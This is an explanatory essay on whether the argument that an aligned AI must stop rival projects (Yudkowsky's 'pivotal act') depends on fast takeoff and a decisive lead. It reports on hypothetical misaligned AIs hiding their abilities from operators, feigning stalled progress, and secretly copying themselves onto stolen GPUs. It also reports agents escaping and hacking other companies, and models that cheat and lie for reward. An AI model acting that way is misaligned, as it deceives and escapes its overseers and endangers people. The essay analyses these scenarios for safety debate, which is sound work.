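# Whether the argument that aligned AI must stop its rivals depends on fast takeoff and a decisive lead

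## The claim that an aligned AI must be able to stop rival projects

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. The leading AI companies say they want to build it. In *The Problem*, written for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and a few years later turned it towards the question of how anyone would survive it.

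An AI is aligned if it reliably tries to do what its operators intend, and misaligned if it pursues something else. The fear of misaligned AI rests largely on two ideas. High intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a very capable AI need not be kind. And almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources, improve itself and hide its intentions until nobody can stop it. MIRI illustrates this with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It bears people no ill will, but their bodies contain atoms it could use. People disagree about how likely such an outcome is, and a Lawfare review calls the central thesis of Yudkowsky's 2025 book on the subject unproven.

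MIRI (2026) holds that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, catastrophe is the most likely outcome. If that is right, a company that aligned its own system would remove only the danger from that system. A competitor with worse methods or less patience could still build an AI that kills everyone.

Yudkowsky argues that aligning a weak and harmless AI achieves little, and that alignment has to work on an AI strong enough to keep everyone else from building one that destroys the world. Many people who share his worry about misalignment reject this rival-stopping argument, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects AI to improve gradually with many systems in use at once.

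### Points 4 to 7 of *AGI Ruin*

The best-known statement of the argument is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. In point 4, Yudkowsky argues that the world faces a time limit. It cannot simply decide against building AGI, he writes, because GPUs (the chips used to train and run AI) are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps improving and spreading. He claims that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to, followed by weaker and weaker actors. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the deadline. Removing it would require completely halting both hardware and software progress across the whole Earth.

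He does not explain how he arrived at two years or five actors. Elsewhere in the essay the gap is six months, one year or three years, so both figures look like order-of-magnitude guesses.

Point 5 concerns weak systems. People often propose using AI only for some task that seems safe. Yudkowsky usually replies that doing only the safe task "will not prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later". (Facebook's laboratory is his example of a large actor whose leaders scorn talk of AGI safety.) He adds that anyone who merely wants an object that does nothing dangerous could try a sponge. He calls a sponge passively safe, meaning that it lacks the power to do harm and nobody has to give it good aims.

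In point 6 he says that while the number of actors with AGI is "few or one", they must use it for a "pivotal act" that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI. His standard example is "burn all GPUs", which tiny self-directed machines would do by finding the chips all over the world.

He does not advocate this, since such machines would have to work in a very complicated open environment, which would make them needlessly hard to align. He uses the example because he thinks every act that would work lies outside the range of ideas people will discuss as respectable, and with this one he can tell indignant listeners that he has no intention of doing it. He treats it as a "mild overestimate" of the power the real act would take. He also uses it to test alignment proposals, by asking whether they could align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. In his view, many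 proposals fail, either because the resulting system could not do anything so powerful or because a system that could would not be easy to align.

In point 7, Yudkowsky argues that an AI weak enough to be safe would not be strong enough to stop rival projects. His reasoning is roughly that nobody can stop all AGI projects today, because the people running them do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as those who would stop them. An AI that helped would therefore have to do something that people could not work out for themselves, which takes a lot of power, so it could not be safe through weakness. Two other points support this. In point 8 he argues that skills generalise, so no one can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. In point 30 he argues that people could not check the AI's plan before carrying it out, because if they could fully understand the plan,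 they would not need such an AI to produce it.

His standard for success is low in that he would accept an AGI that carries out the great task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. But he thinks developers cannot get any decent assurance about a system that powerful, because they have to get it right on what he calls the first critical try. They can learn from mistakes with weaker systems, but nobody would survive to learn from a mistake at a dangerous level.

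### Where the term "pivotal act" comes from

Yudkowsky's term "pivotal act" predates the essay and has a broader meaning than he gives it there. According to the forum post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the term was already on Arbital, an online reference work, in 2015, but people seemed to start discussing it only in 2020. It spread quickly after MIRI released a series of recorded conversations in 2021. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term to cover actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. "Pivotal" originally covered disasters too, but usage had shifted by late 2021, and researchers now reserve the word for good events that secure a win or make one much more likely.

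The Arbital article compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck that contains some aces, which stand for superintelligences. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis would be welcome, but it is a non-ace, and the dealing continues afterwards. A card would be pivotal if it permanently kept aces from coming up or raised the share of good aces from 10 to 90 per cent. Raising the chance of a good ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be highly desirable but not pivotal. The article defines the term this strictly because people could otherwise present almost any research as pivotal through some long chain of indirect benefits.

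Stopping rivals is only one kind of pivotal act on this definition. Another of Arbital's examples is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal. The researchers wouldn't stop any competitor, but if the nearest one were six months behind, they would have 5,000 years of their own time, which they could spend on alignment. Points 4 to 7 call for something narrower, an act done with an AI's help that keeps anyone else from building a world-destroying AI. "Rival-stopping act" is a less ambiguous name for this.

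A later edition of the essay on MIRI's website replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use" in points 6 and 7 but makes the same argument. By then, the older phrase had drawn objections. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes people who think the only or best way to reduce the risk is for an aligned team to forcibly, even if nonviolently, shut down all other AGI projects. He finds their arguments flawed and thinks the intention itself harms the institutions that adopt it.

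### The argument in six premises

Yudkowsky does not lay his reasoning out as a formal argument. The following reconstruction does so, and gives each premise a name.

1. Spread: soon after the first AI able to destroy the world, several other actors can build one.
2. Carelessness: at least one of those AIs will be misaligned.
3. No defence: once a misaligned AI of that strength is running, aligned AIs cannot contain it, so someone has to prevent it from being built.
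4. No other way: law, persuasion and agreement will not prevent it in time.
5. No safe tool: any AI able to prevent it is itself past the danger threshold, the capability at which a misaligned AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity.
6. Window: the leading developer is able to act while few others, or none, have AGI.

The first five premises imply that humanity will survive only if alignment holds on a system past the danger threshold, and does so on the first critical try. Window is the further premise that somebody could then use the system in time.

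Spread follows directly from point 4, and it supports Carelessness. Suppose each of Yudkowsky's five followers has a one in five chance of building a misaligned system. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. If each has a one in two chance, it is about 97 per cent. But if all five copy the same alignment method, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the 67 per cent falls towards 20 per cent. Carelessness is therefore weakest where a working method exists that everyone can easily copy.

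No such method exists now. In lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin 2026), Christiano, who helped invent the feedback training behind today's chatbots, argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and that none of the proposed fixes is reliable yet. Leading developers have this problem too. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien 2026) recounts how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, got onto the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Those agents were below the danger threshold, so the episode supports Carelessness but has little bearing on No defence.

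Points 4 to 7 contain no argument for No defence, which Yudkowsky supports elsewhere in the list. In point 2 he imagines a very capable AI that orders proteins by post, has someone mix them, and ends up with machinery that strikes everyone on Earth within the same second. In points 34 and 35 he argues that people could not keep themselves safe by playing several superintelligences off against one another, because twenty of them with different goals would make a deal that left humanity out. The AIs in the second case do not care about people, and the first case has only one AI. Neither describes a misaligned newcomer in a world already full of AIs of nearly equal strength that mostly do what their owners want. Yudkowsky doubts that such a world will exist, because he expects alignment that worked on weaker systems to break on stronger ones. No defence depends heavily on that separate claim.

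The standing of "No other way" has changed since 2022, partly because of Yudkowsky himself. MIRI moved its main effort from technical research to policy in 2023. In April 2026 he published a post titled *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, and he told the New York Times that he would count his book a success only if it helped bring about an effective international treaty shutting AI down (reported by The Decoder in *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*). This is consistent with point 4, where he allowed that a worldwide halt would lift the deadline, but he now places more hope in one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) have drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments put it into effect today, but that further advances in AI could weaken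 it and that the political will is missing. "No other way" is thus mostly a forecast about politics, and if it proves false, nobody needs to align a dangerous system in a hurry.

The "no safe tool" claim rests on point 7, which leaves a gap. Point 7 shows that the AI must do something people cannot do unaided, but it does not quite show that an AI able to do that could also kill everyone. Yudkowsky fills the gap by claiming that skills generalise, which is an empirical claim about how AI systems acquire abilities.

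He states Window only in passing, with the words "few or one". Elsewhere he has estimated that, in the best case, very few actors will have AGI for three months to two years. An earlier version of the idea, in a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2017), is more explicit. It worked backwards from a good long-run future. Humanity would first need a stable period in which to think, and to reach it someone would have to end the period of acute risk. That would require some new technology, most likely developed with the help of an aligned AGI that had only the necessary abilities. According to a follow-up post, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, this was the course of events that would surprise MIRI least, given a good outcome, and not a plan for MIRI to build AGI itself. The steps also included a trustworthy project, which needed a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety.

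### Needing to stop rivals and being able to

The statement that an aligned AI must stop its rivals combines the claim that humanity needs somebody to stop them and the claim that some developer will be able to.

A large lead plainly matters for the ability to stop rivals. A developer with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world, might manage something on the scale of burning all GPUs. A developer three months ahead of five near-equals probably could not, since they would notice and have similar tools to resist with. It is much less clear that a lead also creates the need to stop rivals. That need comes from Spread, Carelessness, No defence and No other way, and none of these is about the size of the lead. Spread is strongest when leads are short. If Yudkowsky's two years were two months, dangerous rivals would arrive sooner and the leader would have less time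 to stop them. His argument that they must be stopped would still stand, but nobody would be able to do it.

The speed and smoothness of AI progress can also affect the need to stop rivals, mainly through No defence. If AI goes from manageable to overwhelming within weeks, the first misaligned system past the danger threshold faces no system of comparable strength. If each new system is only somewhat stronger than those already in use, it faces many near-equals, and the outcome depends on how far their owners can trust them and on whether attack is easier than defence. So a critic who shows that nobody will get a decisive lead has undermined only Window. To show that the need doesn't exist, the critic has to show that gradual progress makes No defence false, or attack Carelessness or No other way directly.

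Critch's alternative bears on whether an aligned AI needs the ability to stop rival projects. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggests that humanity could turn away from a dangerous path through many acts by many people and institutions, which would take more coordination than a single decisive act but involve less extreme risk. No one developer would need a commanding lead. But much of what he describes would depend on the kind of persuasion and agreement that the premise "No other way" rules out, so anyone who relies on his alternative has to reject that premise too.

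## Takeoff speed, continuity, lead and decisive advantage

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Yudkowsky expects a fast takeoff, and critics of the argument that aligned AI must stop its rivals often reply that it will be slow. But people use "fast takeoff" for at least four different things. They may mean that AI transforms the world in a short time, that its abilities improve suddenly rather than gradually, that one project makes most of the progress, or that someone becomes able to dominate everyone else. Each of these can happen without the others, and they bear on different premises of the argument.

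### Speed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classed takeoffs by how long they last. A fast one takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Using these classes requires agreement on when a takeoff has begun and ended, which people generally don't have. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano instead proposed an economic test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

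An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year. World output currently grows by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. So Christiano is asking whether the world will go through several years of growth at roughly six times the present rate before growth becomes explosive, or go more or less straight from ordinary growth to explosive growth. He cares about this because the answer affects strategy. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he pictures AGI arriving in a world that weaker AI has already transformed, while he thinks his opponents picture a world much like 2018 in which someone is about to get a decisive advantage.

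A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be nearly unprecedented. For *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), researchers at AI Impacts searched estimates of world output back to 10,000 BC for cases where output doubled without first doubling over an interval four times as long. The Industrial Revolution did not qualify. They found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though the figures for both periods are sparse.

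Yudkowsky doesn't think economic output is a good guide to AI progress. In an exchange with Christiano over the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he said he expects growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until everyone abruptly dies. He was willing to argue that no four-year doubling of output would come first, if an AI consuming the solar system counts as output. One reason he gives is that regulation holds output back. An AI that designed a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would change little, because design is no longer the slow step. On this view, AI could improve steadily for years with little effect on economic statistics.

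The test therefore measures how fast AI affects the world, which may differ from how fast AI improves. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* call these "impact takeoff speed" and "capabilities takeoff speed". The two speeds can differ even without regulation. One objection to the test, in the post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, is that AI may be too small a part of the economy to matter until just before it takes over.

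A reply under that post shows when this would happen. Suppose AI can fully replace human workers, so world output is the sum of AI and human output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Four years before AI matched human output, it produced only 1/81 as much as people did. If human output also grew by 3 per cent a year, total output grew about 2.2-fold over those four years, so the takeoff counts as slow.

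If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces about an eighth as much as people do, and the economy has grown by only about a quarter in the preceding four years. The takeoff therefore counts as fast, even though AI output grows smoothly and exponentially in both cases. The reply puts the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff where AI output roughly triples each year.

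"Slow" is also a misleading label for what Christiano expects. A takeoff that passes his test could finish within a decade, which Bostrom would call moderate. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* goes further and weakly predicts that smooth takeoffs would take less calendar time on average than abrupt ones.

### Continuity

A takeoff is continuous if each system is only somewhat stronger than those already in use. In *Continuity Assumptions*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit (2022) contrasts a step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at a single moment, with a curve that looks like a step from a distance but is a very steep slope. The logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−kt)) is an example of the second. It takes a time of about 4.4/k to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. If t is in days, that is more than four days when k is 1 and about an hour when k is 100.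 The rise gets faster as k grows but is never instantaneous.

If AI capabilities grow continuously, there will be systems of intermediate ability. Kulveit imagines one that is slightly superhuman in some field but still bad at planning how to kill everyone, or one that tries clumsily to deceive people. Developers who tested a model for deception throughout its training could catch it at the clumsy stage and learn which remedies work. They might also align a system about as capable as themselves and get its help with the next one. This would weaken Yudkowsky's claim that developers must succeed on the first critical try, and Kulveit thinks 13 of the points in *AGI Ruin*, including points 5 to 7, depend heavily on discontinuity. He does not think continuity makes AI safe, because he can imagine developers aligning each individual system almost perfectly while people as a whole end up powerless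 and have no idea what is going on.

Progress can be continuous in one quantity and abrupt in another. Yudkowsky told Christiano that some step of the process is always continuous on some level, but that this need not help anyone. The first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it went critical. In his main example, an AI that can hide from its operators 95 per cent of what its actions mean is nearly as skilled as one that can hide everything. But the weaker AI will behave well because it expects to be caught, so the small gain in skill that lets it hide everything will also lead it to strike.

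Kulveit accepts that some curves will be smooth and others won't, and says the dispute is about the ones that matter. He also notes that whether progress looks like a jump can depend on the horizontal axis. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, looks like much less of a jump when its strength is plotted against the effort spent on learning instead of the date. For the rival-stopping argument, the curve that matters is the ability to overpower people and any AI systems defending them. Steady progress on exams or in the cost of training is only indirect evidence of how that ability will grow.

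### From preschooler to superintelligence in a day

A commenter on Kulveit's post asked whether his distinction makes any practical difference. The commenter saw no difference between a sudden jump and an AI improving continuously from a preschooler's level to superintelligence over 24 hours. He expected people to waste the time if the climb took two years, but thought thirty years would be "a different game".

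Kulveit replied that even the 24-hour climb differs from a jump. A system that learns so fast would probably have had impressive predecessors, so the rest of the world would not look like today's. Developers also control the training, and with a fast enough automatic monitor they could halt it partway up. The commenter then gave a harder example, which he did not claim was realistic. Someone thinks of a radically new learning algorithm tomorrow, and it goes from random behaviour to preschooler level on the first day and to superintelligence on the second. Kulveit still thought sensible oversight would catch it, perhaps because some small AI disaster had already taught developers to be careful. Another commenter objected that a misaligned AI might pretend to have stalled at human level until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

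Kulveit is right that the difference exists, but it matters very little in the 24-hour case. It helps only developers who already have a monitor the AI cannot fool and who will act on its results even when a rival might be a day behind. A third commenter put the general rule well, saying that a gradual change is as bad as a sudden one once it happens faster than people can observe, decide and act.

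As a rough illustration of the rule, suppose developers need a week to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out. They would complete no rounds of this in a 24-hour takeoff, about 100 in a two-year takeoff and more than 1,500 in a thirty-year takeoff. If solving the problem takes two years of research, they get one round in the two-year case and fifteen in the thirty-year case. The commenter is pessimistic about a two-year takeoff because of this second kind of problem. He expects takeoff to last a year or two, during which the safety problems will have no easy solutions and competition will rule out a pause. Kulveit is more hopeful about that case, because AI might become alarming or manipulative before it reaches human level, and because profits from narrower AI services might reduce the pressure to build AGI. They agree that takeoff would be continuous, but disagree about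 how hard alignment is and how companies and governments behave.

### Concentration and lead

Concentration is the share of progress that happens inside one project. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) uses it to contrast the views of Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expects a single intelligence to outstrip the world's ability to control it, while Hanson expects a population of AIs. Yudkowsky originally thought this would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own ability to improve itself, but he later suggested that his conclusion did not need it.

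Some definitions of continuity include a claim about how concentrated progress is. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* uses the word to cover both progress in line with past trends and the absence of any project that suddenly pulls ahead of all others. These usually go together, but either can occur without the other. A trend can continue smoothly because one company is responsible for nearly all of it. A new algorithm that everyone learns about at the same time could also produce a jump for the whole industry without putting anyone ahead.

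A lead is how far one developer is ahead, either in capability or in the time rivals need to catch up. Takeoff speed determines how large a capability lead a given time lead produces. If capability grows by a factor G at a steady rate over a takeoff of length T, a developer with a time lead of L is ahead in capability by a factor of G^(L/T). If some measure of capability rises a hundredfold in a month, a developer one week ahead is about three times as capable as the next. If the same rise takes three years, a one-week lead puts the developer only 3 per cent ahead. Nobody has a unit of capability that would make these numbers exact, and real progress is not so regular, but it is clear that small time leads matter more in a fast takeoff.

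A developer can lead without making most of the progress, since it may have started earlier. Whether it keeps the lead depends a good deal on how much of the progress it makes itself, because if it relies mostly on published ideas, its rivals will use them too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, built a model of this and later found a mistake in it.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whether an actor has one depends on its rivals. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the winner might also have to withstand future attacks. A misaligned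 AI could therefore kill everyone without having a decisive strategic advantage.

Someone can also have a decisive advantage without taking over the world. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo writes that the holder might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck. This matters for the Window premise because the rival-stopping argument needs someone both able and willing to stop every rival, and a developer that is able might still refuse.

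The American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945 may be an example of a decisive advantage. Participants in an online reading group on Bostrom's book disagreed about it (Grace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*). One thought that the United States could have dominated the world by using its first few bombs on Soviet cities and quickly building more. Another doubted that it ever had the advantage, because the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, it had a good air force, and Stalin did not care about casualties. A third remarked that the United States would probably not have accepted even odds of hegemony or destruction, but that an AI indifferent to risk might. These are guesses about events that never happened, so they settle little, but they show how hard it can be to tell whether someone holds a decisive advantage before anyone tries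 to use it.

In the same discussion, Christiano considered how a small team could gain a decisive advantage. If AI made a team with a billion-dollar budget 1,000 times more productive, the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at 10,000 times it would have only a modest fraction of world output. He thought the more realistic route was a sudden change in which kinds of resources matter. If AI research went quickly from a small part of the world's activity to most of it, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent. The change would have to be fast and others would have to fail to foresee it, which he considered not too likely.

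Others in the group thought he was setting the bar too high, since a project might steal resources, or might need to control only the parts of the economy that matter, such as armies. They cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. But disease and large numbers of local rebels helped the Spanish. Kokotajlo, who joined the discussion years later, replied that an AGI would have local allies too. If he is right, comparing budgets will underestimate what a small project can do.

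### Mixed cases

A government laboratory could take eight years to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence and tell nobody. Its staff would see slow, continuous progress and have time to study all of Kulveit's in-between systems, while everyone else would see nothing for eight years and then a jump. Christiano's test would not detect the takeoff while it was happening, because the laboratory sells nothing. (A participant in Grace's reading group compared a superintelligence to an island whose internal trade is invisible to the outside economy.) If nobody else made similar progress, the laboratory would very likely end up with a decisive advantage. But eight years is a long time to avoid spies, hacking, leaks and defections, all of which Kokotajlo lists as things that shorten a lead.

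Suppose five developers use the same published method and go from human-level AI to far beyond it within a month, each a few days behind the next. This is a fast takeoff by any definition, and it might include a true jump in capability. But even if the leader is twice as capable as the next developer, it would have to find and stop four well-equipped rivals around the world before they caught up. It might manage this if attack is much easier than defence and it has prepared in advance. Otherwise nobody has a decisive advantage, and there are five very powerful systems that nobody has had time to study.

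Takeoff may also start slow and become fast. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes AI improving gradually until it is somewhat below human level in general intelligence, then improving rapidly once it crosses some threshold. It quotes Eric Drexler, who thinks any fast takeoff would probably come when a slow one was already well advanced. Christiano could then be right about the years before the threshold, even if Yudkowsky is right about the weeks after it. The leader would face rivals and governments that already had strong AI, but the safety methods that had worked until then might stop working.

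The table below shows how likely a decisive lead is for each combination of speed and concentration. Speed here means how quickly AI's capabilities rise, regardless of what happens to the economy.

| | One project makes most of the progress | Several developers share the progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** (days to months) | Likely. Rivals have no time to catch up or prepare. | Doubtful. The leader has days or weeks to act against near-equals. |
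| **Slow takeoff** (years or more) | Fairly likely, if the project keeps its results to itself and nobody steals them. | Unlikely. Rivals stay close and have time to respond. |

Most of the debate compares only Yudkowsky's fast, concentrated case with Christiano's slow, shared one. Issawiki's *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* also lists a scenario from Kokotajlo in which a single project gets a decisive advantage without any discontinuity in AI development. The fast, shared case gets less attention, although it may be the one in which stopping rivals is most necessary and most difficult.

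## The argument when the first system gains a sudden decisive lead

In this scenario, one laboratory's AI goes from moderately useful to far beyond human ability within a few weeks, while the best systems elsewhere barely improve. Yudkowsky has usually had something like this in mind, and his argument is strongest here, but the sudden lead strengthens only some of its six premises.

### What a sudden lead does for each premise

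A sudden decisive lead does not support Spread. If the leader jumped ahead through an idea nobody else has, its rivals must rediscover, buy or steal that idea, which could take longer than the two years Yudkowsky allows. If the leader only spent more money on a method that everyone knows, rivals can follow quickly, but then they were probably not far behind. Yudkowsky believes Spread because chips are widely available and algorithms are published, and those conditions make a long lead hard to gain.

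The leader's jump also doesn't make other developers more careless, and if fewer of them reach the danger threshold in the time that matters, the premise that a careless rival will build misaligned AI gets weaker. If each follower has a one in five chance of misalignment, going from five followers to one cuts the risk of at least one misaligned system from 67 per cent to 20. In point 15 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky does link speed to misalignment, because he expects fast gains in capability to break many of the conditions that alignment relied on, all at about the same time. But this applies to the leader's system at least as much as to anyone else's, so it also makes the leader less likely to have an aligned AI to stop rivals with.

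A sudden jump most strengthens the claim that people would have no defence, because there would be no AIs of nearly equal strength and people would have to defend themselves with whatever they had before the jump. MIRI's edition of the essay gives, as one example of a dangerous level of capability, an AI that can get onto the internet without permission and hack enough machines to build something smarter than itself.

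A sudden jump also strengthens the premise that there is no other way to stop rivals, because politics takes time. Governments cannot negotiate a treaty in a few weeks, and a jump gives them little warning that they need one. Even Christiano thinks the warning may be poor. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, he agrees that there probably won't be a strong consensus about catastrophically risky AI until it poses a meaningful existential risk each year. However, a sudden jump doesn't limit what governments could do in the years before it. Someone who expects a jump has good reason to want a treaty in force beforehand, which is what MIRI now campaigns for.

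If AI passes from weak to deadly with nothing useful in between, it follows almost automatically that no system is strong enough to stop rivals and still too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky adds in point 11 that developers cannot train an AI for such a task by letting it practise. A million failed training runs at building nanotechnology would cost too much, and nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all the world's GPUs, "because people will notice". The AI would have to apply what it learned on cheap, safe tasks to one it had never done.

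A sudden decisive lead gives the first actor a window in which it could stop its rivals, because it alone has AGI and its AI is much stronger than anything that could resist it. How long the window stays open is a separate question.

### A large lead that is about to end

Yudkowsky most often puts the next project six months behind the leader. The argument therefore requires both that the leader is far enough ahead to stop everyone on Earth and that everyone else is about to catch up.

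The leader's power to stop its rivals depends on how far ahead it is at the time, while a rival's power to destroy the world depends mostly on reaching a certain level of capability. If capability doubles every month, a developer six months ahead is 2⁶, or 64, times as capable as the next, but the next will still reach in July the level that the leader reached in January.

The outcome in July depends on whether the leader has kept improving. If its AI is aligned and still 64 times as capable as the newcomer, it might notice the newcomer and disable it, or protect people from it. The leader would then have to stay ahead and watchful, but would not need to carry out one great act by a deadline. If progress instead flattens out after the jump, perhaps because the leader has run out of chips or good data, the newcomers will catch up, and the leader must act before they do. Yudkowsky's urgency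 fits this second case better. In both cases, the AI that does the work is far past the danger threshold, so his claim that alignment must work on a dangerous system still holds.

If there is a deadline, it is very tight. Yudkowsky writes that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that really work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, which is also the lead he most often imagines. A real leader would have no textbook, and after a sudden jump it would have hardly studied its new system and would have no earlier system of similar strength to learn from. Yudkowsky says in point 26 that finding that a medium-strength AI was planning to kill everyone would not tell the leader how to build a stronger one that wasn't. The leader could refuse to run the AI, but he says another company would then destroy the world two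 years later.

A sudden lead gives the leader the power to stop its rivals but takes away much of the time it would need to use that power safely. Yudkowsky would agree, since he does not expect the leader to succeed.

### Yudkowsky's reasons and Christiano's replies

*AGI Ruin* begins its list with AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that surpassed everything people had learned about Go after about a day of playing against itself, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky concludes that neither human ability nor human learning speed will limit AGI, and that by default events will move too fast for people to react easily.

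AlphaZero shows that an AI can pass quickly through the human range at one task. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can easily play a huge number of games. Yudkowsky's own point 11 implies that an AI cannot practise stopping rival projects in this way, so he would need another reason to think it could suddenly become good at this.

In 2021 Christiano told Yudkowsky that he was significantly overestimating how far AlphaZero departed from the earlier trend. He also expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks. He thinks big jumps happen in fields where few people work, because nobody has yet made the easy improvements. He said that by the time AGI is near, a project hoping for an AlphaZero-style surprise would be competing with an industry that had invested trillions of dollars.

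The difficulty with this reply is deciding what counts as a field. Plenty of people worked on balloons and airships when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, but few worked on heavier-than-air flight. Similarly, many people work on AI now, but few may be working on the particular idea that leads to AGI. Christiano answers that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one and takes work to catch up. If people care about the area, they notice the new approach and invest in it before it overtakes the old one, so an observer would see smooth progress in both as the gap closes. He accepts that a private project could look like a jump to outsiders if it stayed secret for long enough.

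Yudkowsky's second reason comes from human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans have very similar brains, yet only humans build nuclear plants. Natural selection never trained anyone to do this, and the ability came as a by-product of selection for skills such as chipping stone axes and outwitting other people. He infers that a small change in design can sometimes bring a great many abilities at once. In point 15 he adds that the human takeoff was very quick by evolutionary standards, with farming starting roughly 40,000 years into a 50,000-year takeoff. He says people broke with what evolution had selected them for only later, in a fast burst of new technology that included contraception.

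Christiano argues in disagreement 10 that Yudkowsky applies this analogy poorly and is clearly overconfident about sharp gains. Evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas AI developers try to make every system useful, so they should find and sell systems with the abilities in between. In disagreement 18, he calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy for training an AI, because developers can deliberately shape the training. He suggests animal breeding as a better analogy. He thinks that if humans had been carefully bred to be friendly and to accept correction, they would quite likely have those qualities across the present range of human ability.

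Human evolution proves that a design exists in which a small change brings wide ability. It does not show how likely engineers are to find such a design suddenly, since it is a single example that nobody was steering. Christiano can point to many technologies that developed gradually, but Yudkowsky would reply that AGI could do almost everything and most of those technologies could not. Neither kind of evidence justifies much confidence about how sudden takeoff will be.

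Yudkowsky's third reason is that an AI might improve itself. In the 2021 exchange he described a company that uses an AI on a dozen minor experiments and then lets the next version work on its own design. The result is better at redesigning AIs, so the excited staff give it ten times the computing power. It eventually realises that it should hide its abilities, and builds a secret copy of itself on stolen GPUs. He stressed that this was only one path he could not rule out.

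Christiano argues in his disagreement 4 that AI will improve itself much as people improve it now, by doing research and development. On this view, AI will get better at this work gradually, so there is no crucial moment when it becomes "smart enough to improve itself". He also thinks Yudkowsky expects very fast self-improvement to come before AI makes superhuman contributions in other areas, including alignment research, and he finds that expectation mostly unjustified.

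Christiano's own forecast is still fast. He told Yudkowsky that once AI doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research, it might take only six months to double it again, and then three. If the intervals kept halving, infinitely many doublings would fit into twelve months. Something would stop this first, but the example shows that a smooth process can be very quick. In his 2022 list he agrees that the time between AI having a large impact and the world becoming unrecognisable is more likely to be years than decades, with "a real chance that it's months".

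Yudkowsky and Christiano mainly disagree about whether the world will see a takeoff coming and whether one project will get far ahead. In 2021 Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his economic test, at about 30 per cent, and the chance of Yudkowsky's more extreme scenario at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent. He had meant the test to require faster growth than any in history. When someone mentioned two early counterexamples that AI Impacts had found, he agreed that he had been wrong about this, though he doubted the figures. These odds are five years old and predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of how much the two men disagreed than of how likely a fast takeoff is now.

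Christiano also predicted in 2021 that there would be "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", and that they would greatly speed up programming before anything drastic happened. Coding has gone roughly like that so far. This is some evidence for Christiano's view, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had said that his confident claims were about a later stage of AI.

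### When AI research speeds itself up

Most recent work on sudden gains studies a feedback loop across a whole research organisation, which is closer to Christiano's picture of self-improvement than to a program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the loop can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and computers together. A larger AI share of the work is not enough to show that the loop exists. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes the criterion that, throughout a series of systems, each must help to build the next, and the next must be better at improving AI. The better system can make a similar gain with less effort, or a bigger gain with the same resources.

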